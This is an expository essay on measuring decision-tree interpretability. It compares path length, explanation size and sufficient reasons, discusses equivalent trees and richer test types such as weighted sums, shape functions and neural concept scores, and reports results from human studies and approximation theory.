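A prediction can need far fewer reasons than its path has tests, because some tests make others redundant. For example, a case with x = 12 and y = 5 might pass four tests on its way to a leaf: x ≤ 50, x ≤ 30, x ≤ 20 and y > 3. Any number that is at most 20 is also at most 30 and at most 50, so this path of length 4 reduces to two conditions, x ≤ 20 and y > 3.

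### Repeated tests of one attribute

*Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) proposed a count that ignores such repeats. It defines the *explanation size* e(ℓ) of a leaf ℓ as the number of distinct attributes on the path to it, which is 2 in this example. A tree's worst-case explanation size is max e(ℓ), and its average is Σ p(ℓ)·e(ℓ). These are the formulas for depth and average path length, with distinct attributes counted instead of tests. Explanation size never exceeds path length, and the two are equal when no attribute repeats.

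Their first example comes from data on electric drives. Two trees of the same size and similar accuracy each have a leaf that covers about 11,500 training cases of the same class. In the tree from CART, the standard greedy learner, the rule for that leaf sets a range for one attribute, a minimum for a second and a maximum for a third. In the other tree, the rule sets only a range for one attribute.

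A tree with a small explanation size might have to be deep, because it may need to test the same attribute repeatedly. For example, suppose 16 cases are numbered 1 to 16 and their classes alternate between yes and no. Each case also has two yes-or-no attributes, and its class is yes when exactly one of them is present. A tree that tests those two attributes has depth 2 and explanation size 2. A tree that tests only the case number has explanation size 1, but it needs a leaf for each of the 16 cases, so its depth is at least 4. No tree has both the minimum depth of 2 and the minimum explanation size of 1.

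Souza and colleagues prove that minimizing the worst-case explanation size adds a limited amount of depth. If the shallowest tree that classifies all n cases correctly has depth D, then some correct tree has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most 2D + log₂ n. For 1,024 cases and D = 8, the depth is at most 26. A similar bound holds for the averages.

The proof starts from a tree that may split on every value of an attribute at once. Such a tree never needs to test an attribute twice on a path, so its path lengths and explanation sizes are the same. The proof then replaces each many-way split with a small tree of threshold tests on the same attribute, which leaves the number of distinct attributes unchanged. Common values take fewer tests to reach, which limits the depth. A branch that receives a share q of the cases at a split takes at most log₂(1/q) + 2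 tests. Along any path, the logarithms add up to at most log₂ n and there are at most D splits, so the path has at most log₂ n + 2D tests.

The conflict is much greater for some datasets than in the 16-case example. Souza and colleagues construct datasets where lowering the permitted depth by a constant factor raises the explanation size above its minimum by a factor that grows with log n.

The 16-case example also shows a weakness of the count. The condition "the case number is above 6 and at most 7" involves only one attribute, but it doesn't explain why the case is a yes.

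Finding the best tree is too slow in practice, so Souza and colleagues also give a fast algorithm. At each node, it counts the pairs of cases that belong to different classes and multiplies this by the total weight of the cases there. It then looks for tests that at least halve this product on both branches. Among these, it picks the test that leaves the classes least mixed, using CART's measure of impurity. If the path has already tested an attribute, the algorithm first multiplies the impurity by 0.97, so it prefers that attribute to a new one that is only slightly better. When no test halves the product on both branches, the algorithm uses two tests on one attribute to separate the cases below, at and above a certain value. The tree's depth and explanation size are both within a factor of order log n of the best possible. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can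 guarantee a factor of lower order.

They compared the algorithm with CART on 20 datasets, with depth capped at 6.

| Average over 20 datasets | New algorithm | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new cases | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Average path length | 4.31 | 4.70 |
| Average explanation size | 2.93 | 3.97 |

The new trees use about one fewer attribute per prediction than CART's, but their paths are only 0.4 tests shorter. On a dataset of handwritten or printed letters, both methods had paths of almost the same length, just under six tests, but the average explanation size was 3.34 for the new trees and 5.50 for CART's. The new trees were three percentage points less accurate on this dataset (44.9 against 47.9 per cent).

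In CART's capped trees, about 16 per cent of the tests on an average path reused an attribute already tested on that path. Without the cap, the average path had 9.96 tests and 6.68 different attributes, so a third of the tests were repeats. Path length therefore becomes a worse guide to the number of attributes as trees get deeper.

### Tests that make no difference

Merging repeated tests may still leave more conditions than the prediction needs. In a published tree for predicting reoffending, one path tests prior offences twice, and age and juvenile crimes once each, so its explanation size is 3. But Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) point out in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that people with that age and number of prior offences get the same prediction whatever the answer about juvenile crimes, so age and prior offences are enough.

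The conditions that remain form a *sufficient reason*, which is a set of conditions on a case that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. If any one condition were dropped, the rest would no longer guarantee the prediction. One case can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths, so a sufficient reason is not necessarily the shortest one.

For example, one textbook tree predicts whether a person will read or skip a message. It predicts "skips" for every long message and "reads" for every short message that starts a new thread. For short follow-ups, the prediction depends on whether the person knows the author. A short follow-up from a known author therefore reaches "reads" after three tests. But "short" and "known author" are together a sufficient reason for that prediction, because the tree also predicts "reads" for short messages that start a new thread.

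The six-leaf animal tree from the first section has no spare tests, because each leaf holds a different class and a different answer to any test on a path leads to a different prediction. Spare tests can appear only when leaves share a prediction, and with two classes they are hard to avoid. For example, a tree with two tests about different attributes has three leaves. One answer to the first test leads straight to a prediction, say "no", and the other leads to the second test, which separates "yes" from "no". For the "no" at the bottom, the answer to the second test is a sufficient reason by itself, since the other answer to the first test also gives "no". The first test is therefore spare on one of the three paths.

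Sufficient reasons can also be longer than people need, because they must hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. In the animal tree, the sufficient reason for "mammal" is that the animal has a backbone and gives milk. Every real animal that gives milk has a backbone, so in practice milk alone is enough. One of the methods that Izza and colleagues describe can take such facts into account.

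### Rules for which every tree has long paths

A better learning method cannot always remove the spare tests. Izza and colleagues prove this with the rule "predict yes if any of m features is present". As the previous section showed, a tree for this rule has to test all m features before it can predict no, so it must contain a path with m − 1 "no" answers followed by a "yes". That path has m tests, but its last answer is a sufficient reason on its own. Since m can be any number, even the smallest tree for the rule can have a path that is longer than a sufficient reason by any factor.

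In that example, the depth is still a fair count of the conditions that one prediction needs, because a case gets "no" only if all m features are absent. With paired features, the depth is larger than the number of conditions that any prediction needs.

Suppose a machine has n pairs of sensors and shuts down if both sensors in some pair report a fault. To explain a shutdown, an engineer needs to name only the two sensors in a failed pair. To explain why the machine is still running, the engineer needs to name n healthy sensors, one from each pair. With ten pairs, no prediction needs more than ten conditions, but every tree for this rule has depth 2n, which is 20 for ten pairs.

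The previous section gave the case of five pairs. To see why the same holds for any number, follow the path on which the first sensor tested from each pair reports a fault and the second does not. As long as some sensor is untested, the prediction is open:

- If all the untested sensors are healthy, every pair contains a healthy sensor, and the machine keeps running.
- If all the untested sensors are faulty, then any pair with an untested sensor has two faults, and the machine shuts down.

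The path cannot end until it has tested all 2n sensors, so the depth is at least 2n. The depth need not exceed 2n, because there are only 2n sensors to test.

Suppose instead that the last sensor on this path reports a fault. The machine shuts down, and the path to that prediction has 2n tests. With ten pairs, the path has 20 tests, although the prediction has a sufficient reason of only two conditions. The other 18 answers only explain why the path did not end sooner.

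A prediction can also have many sufficient reasons. If all 20 sensors are healthy, any choice of one sensor from each of the ten pairs explains why the machine is running, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 sufficient reasons, each with ten conditions.

The lengths of the reasons do limit how deep a tree has to be. Suppose that, in a classifier with yes-or-no features and predictions, every yes case has a sufficient reason of length at most s and every no case has one of length at most t. Then some tree for the classifier has a depth of at most s × t.

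The tree works in rounds. Each round takes any reason for yes that fits the answers so far and tests its untested features, which takes at most s tests. Every reason for yes contradicts every reason for no on some feature, because otherwise one case could satisfy both. If both reasons still fit the answers, that feature must be untested. Each round therefore tests at least one new feature from every reason for no that still fits. After t rounds, those reasons have no untested features left. If one of them still fits, the prediction is no, and otherwise it is yes.

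For the sensors, s is 2 and t is n, so the limit is 2n, which is exactly the depth that every tree needs.

The bound also makes depth a partial measure of how many reasons predictions need. If the shallowest tree for a classifier has depth 16, then s × t is at least 16, so some prediction needs at least four conditions. Four may be enough for every prediction, though. For example, a machine with four groups of four sensors might shut down if every sensor in at least one group reports a fault. The shallowest tree for predicting a shutdown has depth 16, but four conditions are enough to explain any prediction. The bound applies only to the shallowest tree, so a tree that is deeper than necessary can have very short reasons.

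### How common are spare tests?

A computer can easily remove the unnecessary tests from a path. It takes each feature on the path in turn and lets it have any value. If the case could then reach a leaf with a different prediction, the computer keeps the feature. Otherwise, it drops the feature.

Izza and colleagues use a tree that sorts tic-tac-toe games into two classes by which squares X holds. The tree has eight leaves and depth 5. On one of its longest paths, X holds the bottom-right and top-right squares but not the centre, top-left or bottom-left. Below, the method takes these five squares in the order of the path.

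| Square allowed to vary | Could the prediction change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | No | Drop |
| Top left | No | Drop |
| Bottom right | Yes | Keep |
| Bottom left | No | Drop |
| Top right | Yes | Keep |

The five tests on this path reduce to two conditions. The tree came from a program that learns optimal sparse trees, which balance accuracy against the number of leaves. So even a tree built to be small can have more redundant tests than necessary ones on a path.

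Each step needs at most one pass through the tree, so the total work grows no faster than the size of the tree times the number of features. For trees from a learner called Interpretable AI, removing all the unnecessary tests took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds to learn the tree. None of the remaining tests can be dropped, but together they may not form the shortest sufficient reason. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every tree.

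Izza and colleagues ran the method on trees for 67 datasets. They used two learners. Interpretable AI, which is designed to produce interpretable trees, had a depth limit of 6, and an average of 32.1 per cent of the paths in its trees had at least one spare feature. For the other learner, ITI, the average was 46.9 per cent. The results varied widely between datasets. In Interpretable AI's tree for a dataset on cars, 86 per cent of the 22 paths had a spare feature, while none of the 61 paths in its tree for handwritten digits did.

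They also found paths with spare features in published trees. Between 55 and 75 per cent of paths had a spare feature in three trees, for tic-tac-toe, reoffending and an artificial problem, that came from programs designed to learn optimal sparse trees. In 24 other trees they list from textbooks, surveys and papers, some of them decades old, the share ranges from 11 to 80 per cent.

These shares make the problem look larger than it is. Many of the textbook trees have only three or four leaves, and a two-class tree with three leaves almost always has an unnecessary test on one path. In the trees from Interpretable AI, the affected paths could lose about a quarter of their features on average. For a path with four features, removing one condition is a small improvement for a reader.

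The reduction is much larger in deep trees. One path of length 40 in ITI's depth-48 tree for a thyroid dataset has sufficient reasons of just five or six features. The dataset has only 21 features, so part of the gap comes from the path testing some features more than once. In a tree of depth 17 for predicting income, paths of length 16 had sufficient reasons of five or eight features.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. That conclusion is too strong for the shallow trees they tested, where most paths had little or no redundancy. Their evidence better supports their more practical proposal to compute a sufficient reason and show it to the reader instead of the path.

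### Different trees with the same predictions

Some unnecessary tests come from the order in which a tree tests features, which can be arbitrary. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the rule "x₁ and x₂", which predicts yes only if both features are present. One tree tests x₁ first, and x₂ only if x₁ is present, while the other does the reverse.

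| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Tests, x₁ first | Tests, x₂ first | Conditions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two trees are *predictively equivalent*, meaning they give the same prediction for every input. The path length still differs for the two cases in the middle rows, but the number of conditions needed is the same in both trees. The average path length can also differ, since it is 1 plus the share of cases that have the feature tested first. If 90 per cent of cases have x₁ and 10 per cent have x₂, the average is 1.9 tests for the first tree and 1.1 for the second.

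The order can also mislead a reader about which feature matters more. A common importance score, based on how much each test reduces the mixing of classes, is twice as high for one feature as for the other in the first tree, and half as high in the second.

Both of these trees have depth 2, but equivalent trees can also differ in depth. Suppose that a bank approves homeowners with a good income and tenants with savings. A tree that first tests whether the applicant owns a home has depth 2 and four leaves. A tree that tests income first must then test home ownership on both branches, and then savings for tenants, so it has depth 3 and six leaves. Depth therefore depends partly on which equivalent tree is used to represent the classifier.

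McTavish and colleagues remove the effect of order by turning each tree into a formula. They write each path to "yes" as a list of conditions, join the lists with "or", and shorten the result as far as possible with the Quine–McCluskey method. They do the same for "no". Both of the bank's trees reduce to "homeowner and good income, or tenant and savings", so they are the same classifier.

The shortest formula does not list every sufficient reason. An applicant with both a good income and savings gets approval with or without a home, so "good income and savings" is a third reason. This reason is useful when information is missing. If the bank does not know whether this applicant owns a home, someone following the first tree cannot get past the first question, even though the answer would not affect the result. McTavish and colleagues tested this with CART trees of depth 3, after deleting each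 value in the data with probability one half. By using all the available information, they could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as by following paths.

They also counted how many equivalent trees a learner can choose from. For four datasets, they listed every tree of depth 3 or less that scored within 0.02 of the best. A tree's score is its error rate plus 0.01 per leaf. COMPAS contains records of people released from prison, and the task is to predict whether police will arrest them again within two years. The figures are averages over five subsets of each dataset.

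| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless last tests | Distinct classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

The COMPAS data produce about six trees for each distinct classifier. More than four fifths of the surplus trees have a last test that leads to the same prediction on both sides. Leaving those out, there are still almost two trees for each classifier. A defendant who asks for the path behind a prediction could therefore get a different answer depending on which of several equivalent trees the program happened to return.

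In September 2025, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev criticised this method's speed and correctness in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*. The Quine–McCluskey method begins by listing all the sufficient reasons, and they construct trees with 6r + 3 nodes for which a single case has at least 2^r of them. With r = 20, the tree has 123 nodes and the case has more than a million sufficient reasons. Some classifiers also have several equally short formulas, so two runs of the method could produce different formulas for equivalent trees and report the trees as different. McTavish and colleagues require the method to run in a fixed, repeatable way. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that it is then correct, but they doubt that ordinary programming languages guarantee such repeatability.

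Their own test for equivalence runs in polynomial time, and on trees that trigger the worst case it was faster by orders of magnitude. A fast test is possible because it only needs to check pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that hold different predictions. If no single case could reach both leaves in any such pair, the trees are equivalent. Two trees with 100 leaves each have at most 10,000 pairs to check.

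Neither objection matters much for the COMPAS count. Trees of depth 3 have at most eight leaves, so their formulas are short and quick to find. The method also never counts two different classifiers as one, so if the count of 2,135 distinct classifiers is wrong, the true number is lower and the trees contain even more duplication.

### What a person has to follow

A defender of path length can reply that none of this makes a tree quicker to trace. An engineer checking the sensors one at a time does not know in advance which pair has failed. The proof for paired features strengthens this reply, since no order of checking can guarantee an answer in fewer than 2n checks. Path length is the right count for working out a prediction. Souza and colleagues accept part of this point, and cite the finding by Piltaver and colleagues that question depth affects how hard people find a tree to use.

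A sufficient reason is useful for explaining a prediction that has already been made. In an example from Izza and colleagues, conditions that have no bearing on the diagnosis may distract a doctor from the crucial symptoms. This is plausible, but none of these papers tested whether people understand a prediction better from a sufficient reason than from a path.

The path is also easier to check than the sufficient reason, because a reader only has to follow it from the root to the leaf. To confirm that two squares settle the tic-tac-toe prediction, a reader has to find all three leaves with the other prediction and check that those squares rule out each one. That is manageable in a tree with eight leaves. But one of ITI's trees, for data on road accidents, has 9,969 nodes and a path of length 48 with a sufficient reason of nine features. A reader could trace the 48 tests, but would have to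 rely on a computer to confirm that the nine features are enough.

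## Can a tree be made shallow by making each test harder?

Any two-class classifier can be written as a tree of depth 1 if a test can be any yes-or-no question, because the classifier itself takes a case and returns one of two answers. For example, a neural network that sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks is a tree with the single test "does the network classify this applicant as a good risk?", even if answering it takes millions of multiplications. With more classes, the tree needs only enough tests to tell the classes apart. The six-leaf animal tree could have depth 3 instead of 4 if its first test were "is it a mammal, a bird or a fish?"

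Depth therefore depends on the *test class*, the set of tests allowed at a tree's nodes. Adding tests to the class can never make the shallowest tree for a classifier deeper, because the old tree is still allowed. So if a new kind of tree with richer tests is shallower than an ordinary one, that alone is not evidence that it is easier to read. Comparing depths is fair only between trees that use the same test class.

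### One sum instead of a staircase

An ordinary test compares one feature with a threshold. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, build trees whose tests can compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d·x_d > c

An ordinary threshold test is the special case of a weighted-sum test in which only one weight is nonzero. On a graph of two features, an ordinary threshold is a horizontal or vertical line, while a weighted-sum test can be a slanted one. A tree with only ordinary thresholds has to approximate a slanted line with a staircase.

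Suppose a household's monthly income and spending are each 1, 2, 3 or 4 thousand dollars, and the task is to predict whether it can save. The single weighted-sum test income − spending > 0 is enough. If each test can only compare income or spending with a threshold, the tree needs six tests, shown here as a chain.

| Test | Prediction if yes |
|---|---|
| Income at most 1? | Cannot save |
| Spending at most 1? | Can save |
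| Income at most 2? | Cannot save |
| Spending at most 2? | Can save |
| Income at most 3? | Cannot save |
| Spending at most 3? | Can save |

A household that answers no to all six has an income and spending of 4, and cannot save.

This chain has seven leaves, and no threshold tree for the task has fewer. Each leaf of a threshold tree covers a range of incomes and a range of spending, so a leaf that contains two households also covers a household with the income of one and the spending of the other. Two break-even households, such as one with income and spending of 2 and another with income and spending of 3, cannot share a leaf, because the leaf would also cover an income of 3 with spending of 2. The four break-even households therefore need four leaves. By a similar argument, the three households that earn exactly one thousand more than they spend need three more.

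The tree can be shallower than a chain. It has depth 3 if it starts with the fourth test in the table and keeps dividing the remaining tests roughly in half. With n possible values for income and for spending, the smallest threshold tree has 2n − 2 tests, and its depth can be as low as log₂(2n − 1), rounded up. For n = 1,000, that is 1,998 tests and a depth of 11, whereas a tree that tests the weighted sum needs only one test.

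Here the richer test is clearly better for the reader. Most people can compare two amounts of money at a glance, but few would recognise the same comparison spread across 1,998 thresholds. However, a weighted sum of ten features with decimal weights also counts as one test, even though it is much harder to understand.

Murthy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information, because its tests are more complex. Their formulas give a rough idea of how much more. With n cases and d features, there are n × d possible threshold splits and at most 2^d × C(n, d) weighted-sum splits, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d cases from n. For 100 cases and 10 features, that is 1,000 threshold splits and up to about 1.8 × 10^16 weighted-sum splits. Specifying one threshold split takes about 10 bits, and specifying one weighted-sum split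 takes up to 54, so one weighted sum can hold as much information as five thresholds. For 100 cases and only two features, it can hold about as much as two thresholds.

There is also some evidence that people find weighted-sum tests difficult. Slack and colleagues gave participants logistic regressions, each of which is a tree of depth 1 if a test can be a weighted sum. People made more mistakes with these than with deeper threshold trees, although the page layout probably accounts for some of the gap. A tree with a weighted sum at every node would require such a calculation at every level.

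Researchers disagree about whether trees with slanted splits are interpretable. *CART-ELC* (2025) describes them as shallower and still fairly interpretable, while *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) says that slanted splits capture complex patterns but complicate interpretation. *An Evaluation of the Human Interpretability of Explanation* cites a study by Hayete and Bienkowska that found a preference for trees without slanted splits.

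The number of features in each sum may explain much of this disagreement. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) presents a way to learn sums in which most weights are zero. The method can also learn products and ratios if it uses the logarithms of the features. For example, body mass index is weight divided by height squared, so "body mass index above 30" is the weighted-sum test log(weight) − 2·log(height) > log(30). The two tests are equivalent, but a doctor would find the first much easier to read.

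### A curve instead of a threshold

*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (Upadhya and Cohen, 2025) keeps each test to one feature but allows it to be more complicated than a threshold. The test applies a curve f, called a *shape function*, to the feature's value x, and sends the case left if f(x) ≤ 0 and right otherwise. If the curve crosses zero several times, values in separate ranges go the same way. For example, one test could pick out patients whose temperature is below 36 or above 38 degrees, which would take two threshold tests. On a toy dataset, an ordinary tree needs six tests and depth 4, while a tree with shape functions needs two tests and depth 2.

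For each feature, the method for learning these trees first grows a small ordinary tree that tests only that feature. This divides the feature's values into ranges, rather than fitting a smooth curve to them. The method then sends each range left or right so as to mix the classes as little as possible, and picks the feature for which this works best. Each test therefore contains a small tree of thresholds that is not included in the depth of the main tree.

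One test can replace any number of threshold tests. Upadhya and Cohen prove this with a classifier that predicts yes whenever cos(2πωx) ≤ 0, for x between 0 and 1 and a whole number ω. A single shape function can represent this classifier, but a threshold tree needs 2ω tests because the cosine crosses zero 2ω times. (Their proof counts ω + 1, which is too few when ω is more than 1, but the theorem still holds.) The effect on depth is much smaller, because a threshold tree can find the right range by repeated halving. For ω = 500, the tree has 1,000 tests but a depth of 10.

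The 16 numbered cases in the previous section, whose classes alternate between yes and no, show how misleading this can be. One shape function of the case number classifies all 16 correctly. The tree's depth and explanation size are both 1, but the function switches between yes and no 15 times and doesn't explain any of the predictions.

*Literati*, a later paper by Upadhya and Cohen, deals with this by counting the switches, or *change-points*. Its algorithm looks for the tree that minimises

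errors + λ × (number of tests) + α × (number of change-points),

where λ and α are penalties that the user sets. The user can also limit the depth and the number of change-points in any one test. A limit of one gives ordinary thresholds. The table shows the average accuracy on the training data over 24 datasets, in per cent.

| Maximum depth | One change-point per test | Up to two | Up to three |
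|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.6 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| 4 | 87.3 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| 5 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| 6 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 92.7 |

Allowing three change-points per test instead of one raised accuracy by about half a percentage point, while allowing one more level of ordinary tests raised it by between 2.4 and 3.7 points. The deeper trees were more accurate even though they could contain fewer change-points. A full threshold tree of depth 4 has 15, while a full tree of depth 3 with three change-points per test has 21.

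These figures overstate the benefit of depth, because extra levels usually help more on training data than on new cases. The searches with richer tests also often ran out of time at depths 5 and 6, so they may have missed better trees. Shape functions look more useful when the greedy method from the 2025 paper is tested on new cases. Over 26 datasets, its trees of depth 3, 4 and 5 averaged 82.5, 83.7 and 84.9 per cent, while CART's trees of depth 4, 5 and 6 averaged 82.3, 84.0 and 85.1 per cent. On this evidence, replacing thresholds with shape functions saves about one level.

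### Can a reader take the answer from a plot?

Upadhya and Cohen argue that their trees are still easy to follow because a reader can see each shape function on a plot. In one example, a tree predicts from eye movements whether a text is relevant to its reader. The explanation for one prediction has three conditions: two features are below certain limits, and the title has four or five words. They note that a reader examines only one function per test, so the tree's depth still limits the length of an explanation.

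This is a good defence for single predictions. The reader only has to find the range that the case falls into, and a range has at most two ends. A path with D tests therefore needs at most 2D comparisons, however many change-points the functions have.

It is weaker for the whole tree, where every range matters. The three-condition explanation also doesn't show what would happen if the title had six words. With a single threshold, knowing the answer on each side is enough to know it for every value, but a shape function can switch back to an earlier answer as the value increases.

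The need to plot each test also limits how many features it can use. Upadhya and Cohen extend their method to functions of two features, which a reader can view as a coloured map, but they exclude functions of three or more because there is no natural way to draw them. They acknowledge that shape functions may take more effort to interpret than thresholds, and they have not tested their trees with people.

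### Handing part of the work to a neural network

A tree's tests can also use the output of a neural network. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tree to choose a robot's next action from a camera image. The network gives the image a score between 0 and 1 for each concept in a list, such as whether a door is open or an object is inside a container. Each test in the tree compares one of these scores with a threshold.

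A reader can answer the tree's short series of sensible questions by looking at the image, but the tree uses the network's answers. If the network scores a closed door as open, the reader and the robot take different branches. The training method also rewards scores that help predict the right action, so a score may carry information that its name does not suggest.

The design makes errors easier to find. An engineer can see which score sent the robot down the wrong branch, correct it, and check what the tree would have done, without retraining the network. That is an advantage over a network that goes straight from image to action, but it does not let anyone work out the scores by hand.

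Emunds and colleagues put the networks at the ends of the paths instead. Their system plays Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies. Short rules choose a skill, such as surfacing or fighting, and that skill's neural network then chooses each action. They compare their rules with those of NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose the actions directly.

| Rules | Number of rules | Conditions | Average checks | What the rules determine |
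|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 | A movement |
| Emunds and colleagues, fixed choice | 4 | 4 | 3.00 | A skill |
| Emunds and colleagues, flexible choice | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | Which skills are allowed |

The average path length falls from 23.56 to about 3, but the shorter paths end before determining the next movement. Emunds and colleagues state that their count covers only the rules, not the neural skills. Each skill's network has three layers of 64 units, and the connections between those layers alone take 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 multiplications. Working out the next movement by hand would require doing these after checking the rules. In the flexible version, another network also chooses among the allowed skills.

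The method of counting also makes the difference look larger. For NUDGE, Emunds and colleagues count every condition in every rule that fails, although a reader can leave a rule at its first false condition. For their own rules, they stop counting as soon as the answer is clear. If every failed NUDGE rule failed at its first condition, NUDGE would average 10.4 checks, with 7.5 for the failed rules and about 2.9 for the rule that fits. Its true average is between 10.4 and 23.56. Both averages also weight every outcome equally, whereas average path length normally gives more weight to the paths that cases take most often.

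Whether leaving out the networks matters depends on what the reader wants to know. One or two checks are enough to explain why the submarine surfaced: its oxygen was low, or it had collected all the divers. NUDGE's rules can explain why it turned left at a particular moment, but the shorter rules can't.

### How much does a new concept cost a reader?

These methods all replace several simple tests with one new concept. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examines which features of a model make it harder for people to use. The longer version of the paper, *An Evaluation of the Human Interpretability of Explanation*, separately estimates the effects of extra lines, new concepts and repeated conditions.

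They wrote rule sets by hand for two invented subjects, recipes for aliens and medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out what the rules recommended, checked a recommendation, or decided whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, excluding the rest mainly for failing the practice questions.

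In one experiment, several rules used the same combination of conditions, such as "windy or sleepy". Half of the questions defined this concept on its own line and then referred to it by name. The others wrote out the conditions each time. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
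| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out, not named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repeat of each condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

The effects of concepts and of naming them were statistically significant for both subjects. After correction for multiple tests, the effects of lines and terms were significant for only one subject, and the effect of repeats was significant for neither. None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

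A new concept therefore added about as much time as six more lines. This comparison slightly overstates the burden of concepts, because people had to work out all of them for every question but could skim most of the extra lines. Even so, replacing a few tests with one new concept may not make a tree easier to understand.

The result on naming is more surprising, because people were faster when complicated conditions had no names, even though programmers often name such conditions to make code easier to read. The named versions had one to five extra lines, which at about a second per line would explain only three seconds of the difference on average. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people lost time using two lines instead of one.

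The small effect of repeats also matters for shape functions. Upadhya and Cohen want to avoid testing one feature several times on a path, partly because repetition may make it harder to understand how the feature affects the prediction. In the alien experiments, repeating a condition hindered people much less than adding a concept did. But the repeats were in separate rules, not on one path, and the concepts were combinations of yes-or-no conditions, not curves or sums. To find out which is easier to follow, someone would have to time people on trees that repeat a feature and on trees that use shape functions.

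### Names, units and familiarity

The aliens' concepts were new to everyone, and people had little chance to get used to them because each question was about a different alien. Lage and colleagues say they do not know whether people would have been quicker with familiar concepts. They cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes worked out a program's output faster when they recognised its intermediate concepts. Shapiro's chess trees relied on the same idea, since an expert had chosen their intermediate steps.

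The names of features matter for ordinary tests as well, as Piltaver and colleagues found, although no count of tests depends on them.

Weighted sums also have a problem with units. Income minus spending is an amount of money, so a reader knows what the result means. A sum that adds 0.6 times a patient's age to 0.02 times a blood count has no natural unit. Its weights are also hard to compare, because they depend on the units used to record the data. If heights change from metres to centimetres, the weight for height must be divided by 100 to keep the predictions the same, although height matters as much as before.

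Some professions already use weighted sums that avoid these problems. CHADS₂, the stroke score that Letham and colleagues used for comparison, adds up small whole numbers of points, and many doctors know what a score of 2 implies. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), each weighted sum resembles a bridge health index, which combines the condition of a bridge's parts into one number. Each threshold resembles the level at which engineers act. For an engineer who uses such an index, "index below 60" may well be a single easy test. But a resident who asks why the bridge is closed would need to know which parts the index covers, how much each one counts, and why the limit is 60.

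## What does a classifier lose when its depth is limited?

Limiting a classifier's depth can barely reduce its accuracy, or it can leave the classifier no better than guessing. The worst case is a rule that predicts yes when an odd number of n yes-or-no features are present. Changing any one feature changes the correct answer, so a leaf can be right about every case that reaches it only if its path tests all n features. A tree that is always right therefore needs depth n and 2^n leaves, one for each combination of features. With ten features, that is 1,024 leaves.

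If all 1,024 combinations are equally common, a tree that stops one level early, at depth 9, scores exactly 50 per cent. A tree with no tests scores the same. Every path in the depth-9 tree leaves at least one feature untested, so half of the cases at each leaf have an odd count and half have an even count, and either prediction is right half of the time. Limiting the number of leaves can reduce accuracy nearly as much, because each leaf at depth 10 covers only one combination. With 64 leaves, accuracy cannot exceed 1/2 + 64/2,048, or about 53 per cent.

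Other rules need just as much depth to be exact but lose very little accuracy without it. The rule "predict yes if any of ten features is present" also needs depth 10. But only one of the 1,024 combinations has none of the features, so a tree that makes no tests and always predicts yes is right for 99.9 per cent of them.

The loss also depends on which cases occur. Suppose half of the cases have none of the ten features, and the rest have exactly one, with each feature equally common. The best a tree of depth 3 can do is test three features and predict no if all three are absent. It misses the cases that have one of the other seven features, which are 35 per cent of the total.

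### When can a shallow tree come close?

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study this question for every possible distribution of cases at once. They start with a two-class classifier c, which could be a neural network, and a test class H. A tree approximates c with error ε if the two disagree on at most a share ε of the cases. Their measure of complexity is the depth of the shallowest tree that achieves this. They define three properties:

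- The classifier is *approximable* by H if, for every distribution and every ε above zero, some finite tree with tests from H has an error of at most ε. The tree can be as deep as necessary.
- It is *interpretable* by H if some function f limits the depth to f(ε) for every distribution, once ε is small enough. How small it has to be may depend on the distribution.
- It is *uniformly interpretable* if the limit f(ε) holds for every distribution and every ε.

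"Interpretable" here means only that a tree of limited depth can imitate the classifier.

Their main theorem applies when H has a bounded *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that the tests can divide into two groups in every possible way. Single-feature thresholds and weighted sums of a fixed number of features both meet this condition. Exactly one of three cases then holds:

1. The classifier is not approximable.
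2. It is approximable but not interpretable.
3. It is uniformly interpretable at a constant depth, so one number κ is a sufficient depth for every distribution and every ε.

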